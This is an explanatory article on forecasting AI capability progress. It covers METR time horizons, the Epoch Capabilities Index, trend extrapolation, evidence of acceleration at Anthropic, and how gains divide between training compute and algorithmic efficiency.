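METR estimates an agent's time horizon as the task length at which its successes give way to failures. Weak agents have plenty of tasks on both sides of that length, but strong agents have few longer tasks because the current collection has only 31 of eight hours or more and none over 30 hours. The upper end of a strong agent's estimate therefore depends heavily on the assumed shape of the curve relating success to task length.

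METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) shows that a model's 50% time horizon can fall when its results strictly improve. The paper altered Opus 4.6's results so that the model passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, and its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Without failures on easy tasks, the fitted curve could drop more steeply, so it crossed 50% earlier. The 80% horizon almost doubled.

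A few tasks can matter just as much. About 15% of the collection is public, and without those tasks Opus 4.6's horizon falls to about seven hours. The task lengths are also uncertain. METR estimates that 80% of timings are within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of the researchers' estimates are within a factor of four. Correcting for this might lower Opus 4.6's horizon by 25% to 40%, although the correction is very uncertain. METR calculates its published error bars by redrawing the tasks and attempts at random many times and refitting the curve each time. The error bars often range from half the estimate to double it, and they do not include the errors in task length.

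METR released version 1.1 in early 2026, partly to narrow these ranges. It increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228, more than doubled the number lasting eight hours or more, and moved its tests to Inspect, a widely used program for evaluating AI. The upper limit for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. But METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 longest tasks.

The new tasks also changed the apparent size of past improvements. GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 minutes to 214, while the November 2023 version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6. The gain between them grew from 16-fold to 59-fold, although neither model had changed. Forecasting a successor's horizon therefore requires measuring the old model on the same version of the test.

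Even version 1.1 soon became too easy. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) called it nearly saturated, and in May METR warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

### How closely the two scales agree

If ECI and time horizon both track general ability, one should predict the other. Epoch AI fitted a straight line between capability and the logarithm of the time horizon using about 60% of the models that had both, then tested it on the remaining 40%. The R² was 0.85, while the median for the single benchmarks it could test was 0.62. The fitted line is:

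time horizon in minutes = e^(3.69C − 4.58)

A rise of 0.5 in C, as in the example of the three tests, therefore goes with a horizon about six times as long. Predictions for individual models can be far off. Claude Opus 4 has a capability of 2.26 in the paper, which gives a predicted horizon of 43 minutes, while METR's original estimate was 86. For GPT-5, the prediction is about 180 minutes and METR's original estimate was 138. Claude's strength in coding may explain some of the error, since METR's tasks mostly involve software.

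### Do equal steps mean equal improvement?

Gregory Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI capability has equal intervals the way a thermometer does, where one more degree is always the same amount hotter. He therefore rejects Epoch AI's claim that a 10-point rise in ECI should in theory be equally "impressive" anywhere on the scale. He concludes that nobody can say in absolute terms whether a new model is a big leap or a small step.

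Lewis objects that the intervals between ECI scores depend on the curve the index assumes. With a logistic curve and a slope of 1, a rise from 27% to 50% on a benchmark is worth one unit, but a different S-shaped curve would give the same rise a different value. The data can't settle which curve is right, because in Epoch AI's own test a straight line cut off at 0% and 100% predicted the hidden scores as well as the logistic curve did. The index also assumes that all benchmarks have curves of the same shape, apart from shifting and stretching, and Lewis sees no reason why chess puzzles and science questions should share one.

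Time looks like a more natural unit. Lizka Vaintrob's *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* makes a similar complaint about ordinary benchmarks, but Vaintrob is less concerned about time horizons for this reason. Still, equal increases in human working time may not correspond to equal increases in ability. Lewis suggests that the time a person needs may grow exponentially as tasks get harder. If so, steady progress in ability would produce exponential growth in the horizon.

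His best example is the step from Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6, which took the 50% horizon from 293 minutes to 719. The update looks historic when measured in minutes, because it added more than all earlier progress in AI combined. It looks merely large in doublings, since it added 1.3, compared with about six between the original GPT-4 and Opus 4.5.

The objection also affects claims that progress has sped up. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates an acceleration in the ECI to April 2024 and finds another in METR's time horizons later that year. Lewis points out that many new benchmarks from this period tested reasoning, just as developers were releasing models built to reason, and that the slopes of benchmarks from 2024 onwards are on average about 1.5 times as steep as those of earlier ones. The newer benchmarks may therefore have exaggerated the acceleration. He calls the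 evidence far from conclusive, since the ECI might have accounted for the steeper slopes correctly.

### Which forecasts survive the objection

Lewis accepts that the measures usually rank models correctly and distinguish very large gaps from small ones. That is enough for many short-range questions, such as whether the successor will score at least 60% on a given test or beat the current model, because these don't require equal intervals. A forecast that the time horizon will double is also fine as a claim about METR's tasks, but it doesn't mean the agent will become twice as capable.

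Extrapolation may well work even on a distorted scale. A commenter on Vaintrob's post asked why a trend that has been straight on such a scale should not stay straight. A forecaster can check this against past releases without knowing what the units mean.

Comparisons between gains are less reliable, because the result can depend on the scale. Suppose three successive agents have horizons of 60, 120 and 210 minutes. The second gain is larger in minutes (90 against 60) but smaller in doublings (0.8 against 1). A forecaster asking whether the next release will improve more than the last one did therefore has to specify a scale, and the answer applies only to that scale. Close comparisons on the ECI are especially doubtful, because a different curve would mainly change the small gaps. Measurement error adds to the doubt, since Epoch AI's range for Gemini 3 Pro runs from 151.5 to 158.4, about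 as wide as the gain a forecaster might be trying to predict.

The objection does not fully apply to effective compute, because comparing the efficiency of two methods requires only a way to tell when two models are equally good. But converting a gain in efficiency into a gain in capability raises the same problem.

### Choosing between them

If the forecast is for a particular use, the best measure is usually one benchmark that resembles it, as long as the old model and its successor are both likely to score well away from 0% and 100%. Epoch AI requires scores between 5% and 95% on at least two benchmarks before it calculates an index for a single field, such as mathematics, and scores outside that range are sensible to rule out here too. The forecaster can work in logits and convert the result back to a percentage for the published question.

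An index is better when the question is about language models' general ability, or when the next version may saturate any single test. It is more suitable for measuring gains over a year or longer, because the difference between two consecutive releases may be smaller than the index's error.

The time horizon is the natural measure of how long a software task an agent can handle, but only for forecasts within the range METR can measure. With version 1.1, that excludes any agent whose time horizon is likely to exceed 16 hours.

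None of the paper's 38 benchmarks involves a physical robot, and METR's tasks mostly involve software, so neither measure would have helped much in forecasting RoboCat's improvement. A forecaster interested in robot arms still needs success rates on specific tasks.

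## How much a new release usually gains

On the Epoch Capabilities Index, each new record among reasoning models has beaten the last by an average of 2.2 points. Epoch AI lists thirteen record-setters among these models, which write out long chains of thought before they answer, from OpenAI's o1-mini in September 2024 to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. The gains varied a lot. GPT-5 Pro beat GPT-5 by 0.3 points, while o1 beat o1-mini by 6. Records came an average of 53 days apart, but the gaps ranged from 16 to 104 days, so gain per year is a better basis for a forecast than gain per release.

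### Turning past releases into a forecast

Which past releases to count depends on the question. Record-setting models are the natural comparison when forecasting the best model from any company, but a company's own earlier releases may be a closer comparison when forecasting its next model. Anthropic released six successors to Claude Opus 4 between August 2025 and July 2026. They gained 3.1 points each on average, from about 1 point for Opus 4.7 to 5.5 for Opus 4.5, and together the gains come to roughly 16 points a year.

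A list of record-setting models leaves out releases that failed to beat the record. GPT-5.1, for example, scored slightly lower than GPT-5, which OpenAI had released three months earlier. A forecast about a named successor should therefore leave some probability for no gain. But six releases are a small sample, so it is often sensible to estimate the rate of progress from the larger class and use the developer's own past releases to judge how much its gains vary.

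The next step is to fit a straight line, score = a + b × t, where t is the release date in years and b is the gain per year. The usual method picks the line with the smallest total squared distance from the scores. For a window of w years, the forecast is:

expected gain = b × w − (current model's score − the line's value today)

The term in brackets corrects for a model that is already above or below the trend. Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5 in June 2026, half a point above Epoch AI's trend line. At 14 points a year, the trend rises about 4.7 points in four months. Subtracting the half point gives an expected gain of about 4.2 points by October.

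The spread is based on how far past models fell from the line. The thirteen record-setting models in Epoch AI's data have a standard deviation of about 1.2 points around it, and GPT-5 Pro was the furthest off, at 2.2 points below. If future models deviate by similar amounts, about nine in ten new records should fall within 2 points of the line.

That range is too narrow, because the line and the scores are uncertain too. Epoch AI recalculates the index 500 times from resampled data and fits a new line each time. It then adds the models' scatter around each line, using Student's t distribution, which allows for larger errors when the sample is small. Finally, it pools the 500 results and takes the middle 90%. For October 8, 2026, this gives a range of 163.2 to 172.4, or a gain of roughly 1 to 10 points over Claude Fable 5.

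The range applies only if a new record-setting model is released on that date, so the chance that none appears must be forecast separately. By mid-August 2026, no public model in Epoch AI's data had beaten Claude Fable 5, and the best public score was 2 points below the line.

### Current rates of progress

Epoch AI's trend lines rise by 14 points a year for reasoning models and 6 points a year for other models. The line for other models runs from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-4.5 in February 2025.

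The measured growth rate of time horizons depends heavily on the starting date. METR (2026) found that the longest 50% time horizon had doubled every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023, and every 89 days since 2024. The growth factor over a given period is 2 raised to the power of the period's length divided by the doubling time.

| Trend | Two months | Four months | Twelve months |
|---|---|---|---|
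| ECI, reasoning models (14 points a year) | +2.3 | +4.7 | +14 |
| ECI, other models (6 points a year) | +1 | +2 | +6 |
| Time horizon since 2019 (doubles in 196 days) | × 1.2 | × 1.5 | × 3.6 |
| Time horizon since 2023 (131 days) | × 1.4 | × 1.9 | × 6.9 |
| Time horizon since 2024 (89 days) | × 1.6 | × 2.6 | × 17 |

A gain in ECI can also be converted into a change in test score. Suppose the current model scores 50% on a hypothetical test like those in the previous section, with a slope of 4. If ECI rises 14 points a year, the expected score is about 60% after two months, 69% after four and 91% after twelve.

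METR's 95% interval for the doubling time since 2023 runs from 107 to 161 days, which means 5-fold to 11-fold growth in a year. The choice of tasks matters about as much, since METR had estimated 165 days for the same period with its older set of tasks.

The estimate has hardly changed since. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, using METR's data file as of October 2026, gives 129 days, with an interval from 104 to 158. But METR last added a model to its public log in May and had no figure for GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.7, so the estimate describes progress up to about spring 2026.

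A single release can also differ greatly from any of these trends. Time horizon grew about 2.5-fold in the 73 days from Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6, while the three doubling times imply 1.3-, 1.5- and 1.8-fold growth. Some of the excess may be measurement error, but the ECI also rose by 5 points when its trend implied less than 3.

### Evidence that progress sped up

A straight-line forecast works only while the causes of progress stay roughly the same. *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*, by Epoch AI, back-tested one by fitting a line to the best models available at the start of September 2024 and comparing its forecast for the next year with what happened. Epoch AI deliberately chose the worst possible date for the test, just before OpenAI released the first reasoning model. The line slightly underestimated progress over that year, and every model that advanced the frontier after the cutoff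 was a reasoning model.

The shortfall is much larger if the forecaster uses the slower line in Epoch AI's current index. That line reaches about 138 when extended to August 2025, and GPT-5 scored 150.

Models have also beaten forecasts of their time horizons, but by less. According to CivAI's *AI models are outperforming expectations*, o3, Grok 4, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max each reached the predicted task length one to three months early.

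Epoch AI dated the acceleration to April 2024 by fitting two connected lines and letting a program choose where they met. It estimated gains of 8 points a year before that date and 15 after. The 90% interval for the speed-up ran from 1.3 to 3.1 times, and the interval for the date ran from March 2023 to August 2024. The data therefore support a substantial speed-up but give only a rough idea of when it began.

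Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) compared eight curves. The slowest was a single straight line, and the fastest was a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date. Another used two separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Epoch AI fitted each curve to the early data, predicted the later scores, then added one more model to the early data and repeated this. It ranked the curves mainly by their errors over the following six months, so the comparison closely resembles forecasting a successor.

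It ran the comparison on four measures:

- **ECI:** the pair of lines predicted best overall, and progress had sped up.
- **METR's 50% time horizon, on a logarithmic scale:** the result was the same.
- **An index of mathematics tests:** the result was the same again.
- **WeirdML V2, a test of writing working code in five attempts without external tools:** a single straight line predicted best, and there was no sign of a speed-up.

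On the first three measures, reasoning models made scores jump once and then rise two to three times as fast as before. However, several accelerating curves predicted almost as well as the pair of lines, and they imply very different scores a few years out. The choice among them matters little over six months but could matter a great deal over two years.

The WeirdML result could mean that the speed-up is narrower than the other measures suggest. Epoch AI notes that developers have concentrated reinforcement learning on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, and that WeirdML's tight limits differ from the conditions of that training. The result may also be due to too little data, since Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML scores from before reasoning models.

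Anyone watching for the next speed-up will also get false alarms. For the Rosetta Stone paper, Epoch AI built a detector that fits two connected lines and raises an alarm if the second is at least twice as steep as the first. On simulated data with moderate noise, it usually detected a real doubling of the slope within two to three months. When the simulated data contained no speed-up, it still raised an alarm 38% of the time on average, ranging from 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the length of the record.

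An alarm from such a detector is therefore weak evidence. If a forecaster puts a 20% chance on progress having just doubled in speed, and the detector would be certain to detect a doubling, an alarm raises that chance to 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.38), or about 40%. Epoch AI ran the detector on the real scores and found a 1.95-fold speed-up in 2024, just short of the threshold. The evidence for that speed-up is much stronger than the detector's result alone, because reasoning models are a plausible cause and two other measures also show it.

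### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best evidence of a further speed-up comes from inside one company, Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on November 5, 2026, found that the company's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8).

The figure comes from Anthropic's version of the ECI. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, by hugobowne, describes it as covering about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, joined to Epoch AI's public data. The two sets share few results, so a score on Anthropic's index can't be compared directly with a public ECI score. A ratio of two slopes on the same index avoids that problem.

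METR worked with Anthropic's data from August 12 to October 29. The extracts quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* list scores for internal models, records of training compute and algorithmic efficiency, counts of code changes, spending on AI agents, and about 15 staff interviews. Anthropic refused a few requests.

Overall, METR thinks Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, but would not be surprised if the pace were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributes about 80% of the current speed-up to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research, though METR calls that share very uncertain. Other causes probably played a large part in late 2025.

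In informal polls, staff who used the most capable internal model gave a far higher figure for their own work, saying on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence, because people answered with little thought and a company doesn't speed up twelvefold when each of its employees does. For example, an engineer who writes code faster may still wait just as long for a training run to finish.

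Outsiders can check very little of this. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check. In a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. He also wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. His agreement adds some support, but he had seen the same data and works for the company under review.

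METR gives two reasons why 1.9 may be too high. The index consists of tasks whose answers are easy to check, so AI may have improved less at other kinds of work. Growth from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look fast. The estimate may be too low if AI takes over more research tasks and speeds progress up again. METR saw no sign of a major bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data over the next 12 months, but it was not confident in this conclusion and had changed its view of the bottlenecks several times during the work. METR also thought Anthropic's public risk report from August had understated the speed-up, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

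### Public and unreleased models

METR's estimate is higher than the 1.7 times Anthropic published earlier because it includes newer models that nobody outside Anthropic can use. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives their codenames as Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, and reports that Anthropic finished training them between July and October 2026.

thezvi concedes that, judging by public models alone, one could argue that Claude Mythos Preview was a single jump and that the rate of progress otherwise stayed the same. In Epoch AI's public scores, the size of the speed-up depends heavily on one or two models. Anthropic's best score rose by about 13 points a year from Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025. It then rose by about 22 points a year until Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, 1.7 times as fast. If the second period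 ends twelve days earlier, with Claude Opus 4.8, the rate is about 16 points a year, only 1.3 times as fast as in the first period.

Anthropic's unreleased models are useful evidence for forecasting its next public one, because they show what the company can already build. If it releases one of them, the public score could rise by several months' worth of progress at once. But it may hold a strong model back or release a smaller one, so fast internal progress doesn't guarantee a fast rise in public scores. The assessment is much less informative about other developers, because METR did not examine their internal data for it.

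### What the finding on compute means

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up, but this does not mean that compute contributed little to progress.

Suppose a company's models used to gain 10 points a year, 6 from growing compute and 4 from everything else. Progress then becomes 1.9 times as fast, at 19 points a year, while compute keeps growing at its old rate and still contributes 6. The other sources now contribute 13, which accounts for all 9 extra points. But compute still supplies nearly a third of the total gain, so progress would slow if the company stopped increasing its training compute.

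The finding is also specific to training compute. AI agents that help with research need their own computing power, so a company could speed up by spending more on them even if its training runs grew no faster than before.

### Choosing between a slow trend and a fast one

A long trend uses more data, so a single unusual release changes it less. But it averages over periods with different causes of progress, as the 2024 back-test showed. A short trend reflects current methods but can change a lot with its endpoints. From GPT-5 Pro in October 2025 to Claude Fable 5, the record ECI score rose by 18 points a year. Starting two months earlier, with GPT-5, gives 15 points a year. Extending that period to mid-August 2026, when Claude Fable 5 still held the record, gives 12.

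A forecaster who uses a short trend therefore needs a reason for its start date other than the rate of progress it gives. The arrival of reasoning models is a good reason, because developers changed how they trained models, and separate trend lines for before and after the change predicted later scores better than a single line on three measures. Measuring progress "since the last big release" is harder to justify because the trend then begins or ends at a point chosen for being unusual.

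The choice between the slow and fast ECI trends matters more in longer forecasts, because the trends move apart by 8 points a year. Over two months they differ by about 1.3 points, less than the usual scatter of individual models, so a forecaster can use either and focus on estimating the release date instead. The difference passes 2 points after about three months, and the choice of trend largely determines a twelve-month forecast.

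For these longer windows, giving each trend a probability is better than picking one. Suppose a forecaster gives 75% to the current rate of 14 points a year, 10% to a return to 6, and 15% to a speed-up to 21. The expected gain over a year is still about 14 points, but the forecast also allows for gains near 6 or 21, which a narrow band around a single trend line would nearly rule out.

METR's result is a reason to put more weight on the fastest trend, especially for Anthropic. But multiplying 14 by 1.9 would count some of the same speed-up twice. METR compared Anthropic's recent progress with a period that ended in October 2025, and Epoch AI's line already includes eight months of later releases from several companies.

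The weights should also depend on the kind of task. The fast trends come mostly from programming and mathematics, so they are a good starting point for an agent that writes software. A forecaster has less reason to expect the same speed-up for an agent that controls a robot arm or does work that a computer can't easily grade, and should give the slower trend more weight in those cases.

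## Dividing a year's progress among compute, data and algorithms

A forecaster can extend a trend of 14 ECI points a year without knowing what causes it, as long as the causes keep growing at the same pace. If the pace of one cause changes, the forecaster needs a rough estimate of how much that cause contributes. For example, if a developer cannot get more chips next year, its next agent will lose the part of the gain that extra training compute would have supplied.

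### The share formula

If training compute grows g-fold in a year and algorithmic efficiency grows a-fold, effective compute, the product of the two, grows by g × a. Taking logarithms turns this product into a sum, ln g + ln a, and the share that belongs to efficiency is:

algorithmic share = ln a / (ln a + ln g)

The split uses logarithms because a model's score on an index like the ECI rises by roughly the same amount each time its effective compute doubles. If compute grows 4.5-fold (g) and algorithmic efficiency improves 6-fold (a), effective compute grows 27-fold. Since ln a is 1.79 and ln g is 1.50, the algorithmic share is 1.79/3.29, or 54%. Of a 14-point gain, about 7.6 points would come from efficiency and 6.4 from compute. The algorithmic share still includes gains from better data.

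| Efficiency gain per year (a) | Share if compute grows 4.5-fold | Share if compute grows 2-fold |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 42% | 61% |
| 6 | 54% | 72% |
| 16 | 65% | 80% |
| 60 | 73% | 86% |

The share credited to efficiency is above half whenever efficiency growth (a) exceeds compute growth (g). The share is not very sensitive to a, which helps because nobody knows a very precisely. Raising a from 6 to 60 moves the share by only 19 percentage points, and lowering g from 4.5 to 2 has nearly the same effect. Forecasters therefore have as much reason to worry about g as about a, although researchers have argued far more about a.

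### How fast training compute is growing

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* uses Sevilla and Roldán's 2024 estimate that the training compute of notable models was growing 4.1-fold a year. The table's slightly higher figure of 4.5 fits Epoch AI's data on leading models, as the next part shows.

More recent evidence suggests that the compute used in a single leading training run has grown more slowly. Each GPT model up to GPT-4 took roughly a hundred times as much compute as the one before. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, OpenAI broke this pattern with GPT-5, which would have needed about 10^27 FLOP of pretraining (the first large pass over data, before any reinforcement learning) to continue it.

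Anthropic has since disclosed that most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a report from a Chinese AI news outlet, adds that many took much less. GPT-4 probably took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in early 2023. A model trained three years later with just under 10^26 FLOP would have used about five times as much, which is growth of about 1.7-fold a year. This estimate is rough because it compares two companies and relies on an outside guess about GPT-4, but it is well below 4.5-fold.

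A more exact figure isn't available, because most laboratories keep their training compute secret. The 2-fold column in the table is a reasonable slow case for a single developer's largest public models. It doesn't cover the developer's total compute use, which may be growing much faster as researchers run more experiments.

### Two estimates from past models

Ho and colleagues, whose definition of algorithmic progress most later studies follow, compared hundreds of language models from 2012 to 2023. They estimated that the compute needed for a given performance halved every eight months, a 2.8-fold efficiency gain each year. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* summarises the result as a rise of about 22,000-fold in efficiency and 10 million-fold in the compute used in training runs. Putting these totals into the formula gives algorithms 38% of the progress and compute 62%.

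This kind of study has trouble separating the two causes because the newest models tend to have both the newest methods and the most compute. One critic, Whitfill, argues that correcting for this would divide the 22,000 by about ten. The algorithmic share would then be 32%, which is not a dramatic change. A larger problem for a forecaster today is that the data end in 2023, before reasoning models.

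Epoch AI tried to get around the first problem in its Rosetta Stone paper, which covers more recent models. It assumed that a model's capability C depends on its training compute F like this:

C = k ln F + b

Here, k is the value of extra compute, and b is the quality of methods and data. If b stays the same, doubling compute adds k × ln 2 to capability.

To estimate k, the researchers looked for models that differed in size but shared a training recipe. They found enough data for three families, all from Meta (LLaMA, LLaMA 2 and LLaMA 3.1), with four models in each. Within a family, b should be constant, so the slope of capability against ln F gives k. On average, k was 0.168 across the three families. They then calculated b for each leading model by subtracting k ln F from its capability, and found that b rose by 0.297 a year.

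To convert this into an efficiency gain, suppose a developer wants to reach the same capability a year later. Since b has risen by 0.297, k ln F can fall by 0.297, so ln F can fall by 0.297/0.168, or 1.77. The compute needed therefore falls by a factor of e^1.77, or about six.

The same numbers also account for the total rate of progress:

- Compute growing 4.5-fold: 0.168 × ln 4.5 = 0.253 units a year
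- Better methods and data: 0.297 units a year
- Total: 0.550 units a year

Epoch AI measured 0.55 units a year among frontier models. The match suggests that the arithmetic is right, but it isn't independent evidence for the split. Because b is the progress that compute doesn't explain, the two parts add up to about the right total for any value of k, as long as the compute figures are right.

The split depends on k, and the three families give different values for k. The last column of this table shows the share that the formula gives for each estimate, assuming compute grows 4.5-fold.

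| Family used to estimate k | k | Efficiency gain per year (95% interval) | Algorithmic share |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 5 (2 to 10) | 52% (32% to 60%) |
| LLaMA 2 | 0.20 | 4 (1 to 10) | 48% (0% to 60%) |
| LLaMA 3.1 | 0.12 | 20 (7 to 50) | 67% (56% to 72%) |

A low k means extra compute improved that family's models only a little, so more of the industry's progress must have come from something else. Epoch AI was more suspicious of the LLaMA 3.1 result, which is far above most earlier estimates, but had no strong reason to leave it out. All three values come from one company's models, and the method assumes the same k applies to OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

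A second calculation in the paper uses the models with the highest b at each date, which are the most efficient models but not always the most capable. Their efficiency rose about 9-fold a year, with estimates from 3-fold to 40-fold. If compute grows 4.5-fold a year, efficiency gains account for 59% of the progress.

### Catching up and moving ahead

Some estimates of a are much higher, between 16 and 60. They measure how quickly the compute needed to match an existing model falls once that model exists. This drop is real, and it matters for predicting how soon a cheap model will match today's best one.

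Critics reply that a few inefficiently trained models account for most of the effect. Many people believe that xAI and Meta used enormous amounts of compute to make up for inefficient methods in Grok 3 and some of the Llama models. The next model to reach the same score with less compute will look like a huge advance, even if its developer uses methods that OpenAI or Anthropic already had. The critics expect that excluding these cases would bring the estimate close to those of earlier work.

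Suppose a company uses 10^26 FLOP to train a model in January, when the best available methods needed only 2 × 10^25. A year later, a competitor matches the model with 3 × 10^24. The competitor used 33 times less compute, but the best methods improved only 6.7-fold. The remaining factor of five comes from the first company's inefficient use of compute.

The lower figure applies to the successor to a leading model, because its developer has nobody more efficient to copy. The higher figure may suit a forecast about a company that is behind. If xAI's last model was inefficient, xAI could improve its next one very quickly by adopting methods that its competitors have used for a year, and a forecaster could reasonably use a value of *a* well above 6. Forecasters should not use the 16 to 60 range to set the industry-wide share.

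### When a method works better at larger scale

The calculations so far all use one number for the efficiency gain, but the gain can depend on scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* gives the best evidence of how much this matters.

Its researchers first trained small transformers with one modern component removed at a time and measured how much more compute each version needed. Most components made less than a twofold difference, and their gains overlapped. Multiplying the separate gains predicted that a modern transformer would be 21.7 times as efficient as an LSTM, the older type of network, but the measured figure was 7.9. Even after including other researchers' estimates for untested changes, such as better datasets, they found a total gain of less than 100-fold, compared with the 22,000-fold of Ho and colleagues.

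They then trained the networks at a range of sizes and found that most of the missing gain came from two changes whose value grows with compute: replacing the LSTM with the transformer, and correcting how developers divide compute between a larger model and more training data. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues recommended putting most of any extra compute into a larger model. DeepMind's Chinchilla study showed in 2022 that model size and training data should grow in equal proportion. Following the earlier recommendation wasted little compute in small training runs and much more in large ones.

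Extending the measured curves to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, a typical budget for a notable model in 2023, gave these gains over an LSTM:

- The transformer, with compute divided in the old way: 352-fold
- Dividing compute in the Chinchilla way: 3.7-fold
- Everything else: 2.6-fold

Together they come to about 3,360-fold. The first two account for 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale.

The curves had to be extrapolated a long way, since the largest network in the experiments had only 29 million parameters. When the researchers made the difference between the LSTM and transformer curves 25% larger or smaller, the two changes still accounted for most of the gain, but the figure of 352 is much less certain. Their total is also 6.5 times smaller than the earlier figure of 22,000. Better data might explain some of that gap, as might many small innovations that they did not test.

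Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* accepts that the paper has good evidence for the importance of scale-dependent algorithms, but adds that the apparent gain would have been far smaller without more compute. This makes it hard to say how much of the gain came from the algorithms. Suppose a new method doubles efficiency at this year's scale and triples it at next year's, when training runs are 4.5 times larger. A developer who adopts the method and scales up gets 13.5 times the effective compute. If a forecaster counts the method first, its contribution is a doubling, or 27% of the gain on a log scale. If the forecaster counts the compute first, the method's contribution is a tripling, or 42%. Both splits add up to the right total, and no further data would show that one of them is correct.

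Over a short window, the disagreement is usually smaller than that. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an invented example in which mixture of experts, a design that uses only part of the network for each token, provides a 1.1-fold gain at 10^20 FLOP and a 4-fold gain at 10^25. If the gain rises steadily in between, a 4.5-fold increase in compute makes it only 18% larger. Davidson thinks AI companies probably measure their algorithmic progress every few months, and that scale-dependence barely inflates measurements made that often. The experiments support this only indirectly, because they stop at methods from 2023, but the argument seems right for any method whose advantage grows gradually.

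The measured rate of algorithmic progress also depends on the reference model. In a series of modern mixture-of-experts transformers, each model might use the same algorithms but more training compute than the last. Compared with an LSTM, their efficiency appears to grow 63% a year, because the LSTM falls further behind as scale increases. Compared with an ordinary transformer, they are always about twice as efficient, so the growth is zero. A forecaster wants to know how much better next year's methods will be than this year's, but a rate measured against an LSTM could stay high even if methods did not improve at all. This is a good reason to prefer Epoch AI's recent models to a trend that goes back to 2012.

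Researchers also need compute to find new methods. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) catalogued 36 innovations in the pretraining of Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimated the compute used to develop each one. Among the innovations that needed a lot of compute, the requirement doubled every year. Barnett concluded that a cap on compute alone would probably not affect innovation dramatically. But a company that stopped buying chips would lose some algorithmic progress as well as scale, so the share of progress attributed to compute understates what it would lose.

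### What the laboratories report

The strongest statement in favour of algorithms comes from Jared Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, who wrote that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in capabilities over the past few years. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), published on December 4, gives the company's record of pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text before any reinforcement learning. 机器之心 reports that Kaplan also claimed a developer might stay at the frontier without any single training run above 10^26 FLOP, as AI makes researchers more productive. He still called compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, since experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning all need it.

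Kaplan gave no percentage. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, puts the algorithmic share at 60% to 80%. By the formula, if compute grows 4.5-fold a year, efficiency would have to grow about 9.5-fold for a 60% share and 410-fold for an 80% share, and nobody has found 410-fold growth. If compute only doubles, efficiency would have to grow 2.8-fold and 16-fold for the same shares. Greenblatt's range and Kaplan's statement are therefore easy to reconcile with Epoch AI's sixfold estimate if compute per training run has been growing slowly.

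At Anthropic, recent progress has apparently depended more on algorithms than on compute, though the company's figures may not apply to its competitors. Sam McCandlish, who co-founded Anthropic with Kaplan, also said that much of the recent gain came from algorithms and that Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than other developers, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs，近期 AI 能力提升相比算力更依赖于算法改进*. Kaplan and McCandlish can see the training records, so their view deserves considerable weight. But they have released only an upper limit on compute for most of the models, so outsiders can't repeat the calculation.

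The loss figures show that a lot of progress happened after pretraining. Three versions of Claude Sonnet, released between June 2024 and February 2025, had the same pretraining loss of 0.279, while their scores on Anthropic's internal capability index rose from 130 to 140.5. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi similarly credits nearly all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 to post-training and reasoning models.

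Post-training can change the algorithmic share greatly from one year to the next. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* quotes an estimate by Ho and Berg that the switch to reasoning models was worth a tenfold increase in pretraining compute. If compute grows 4.5-fold in a year and pretraining methods become three times as efficient, the algorithmic share is 42%. If reasoning models also arrive that year, efficiency rises 30-fold and the share is 69%. However, reasoning models also cost much more to run, so one could fairly count part of their advantage as extra compute at run time.

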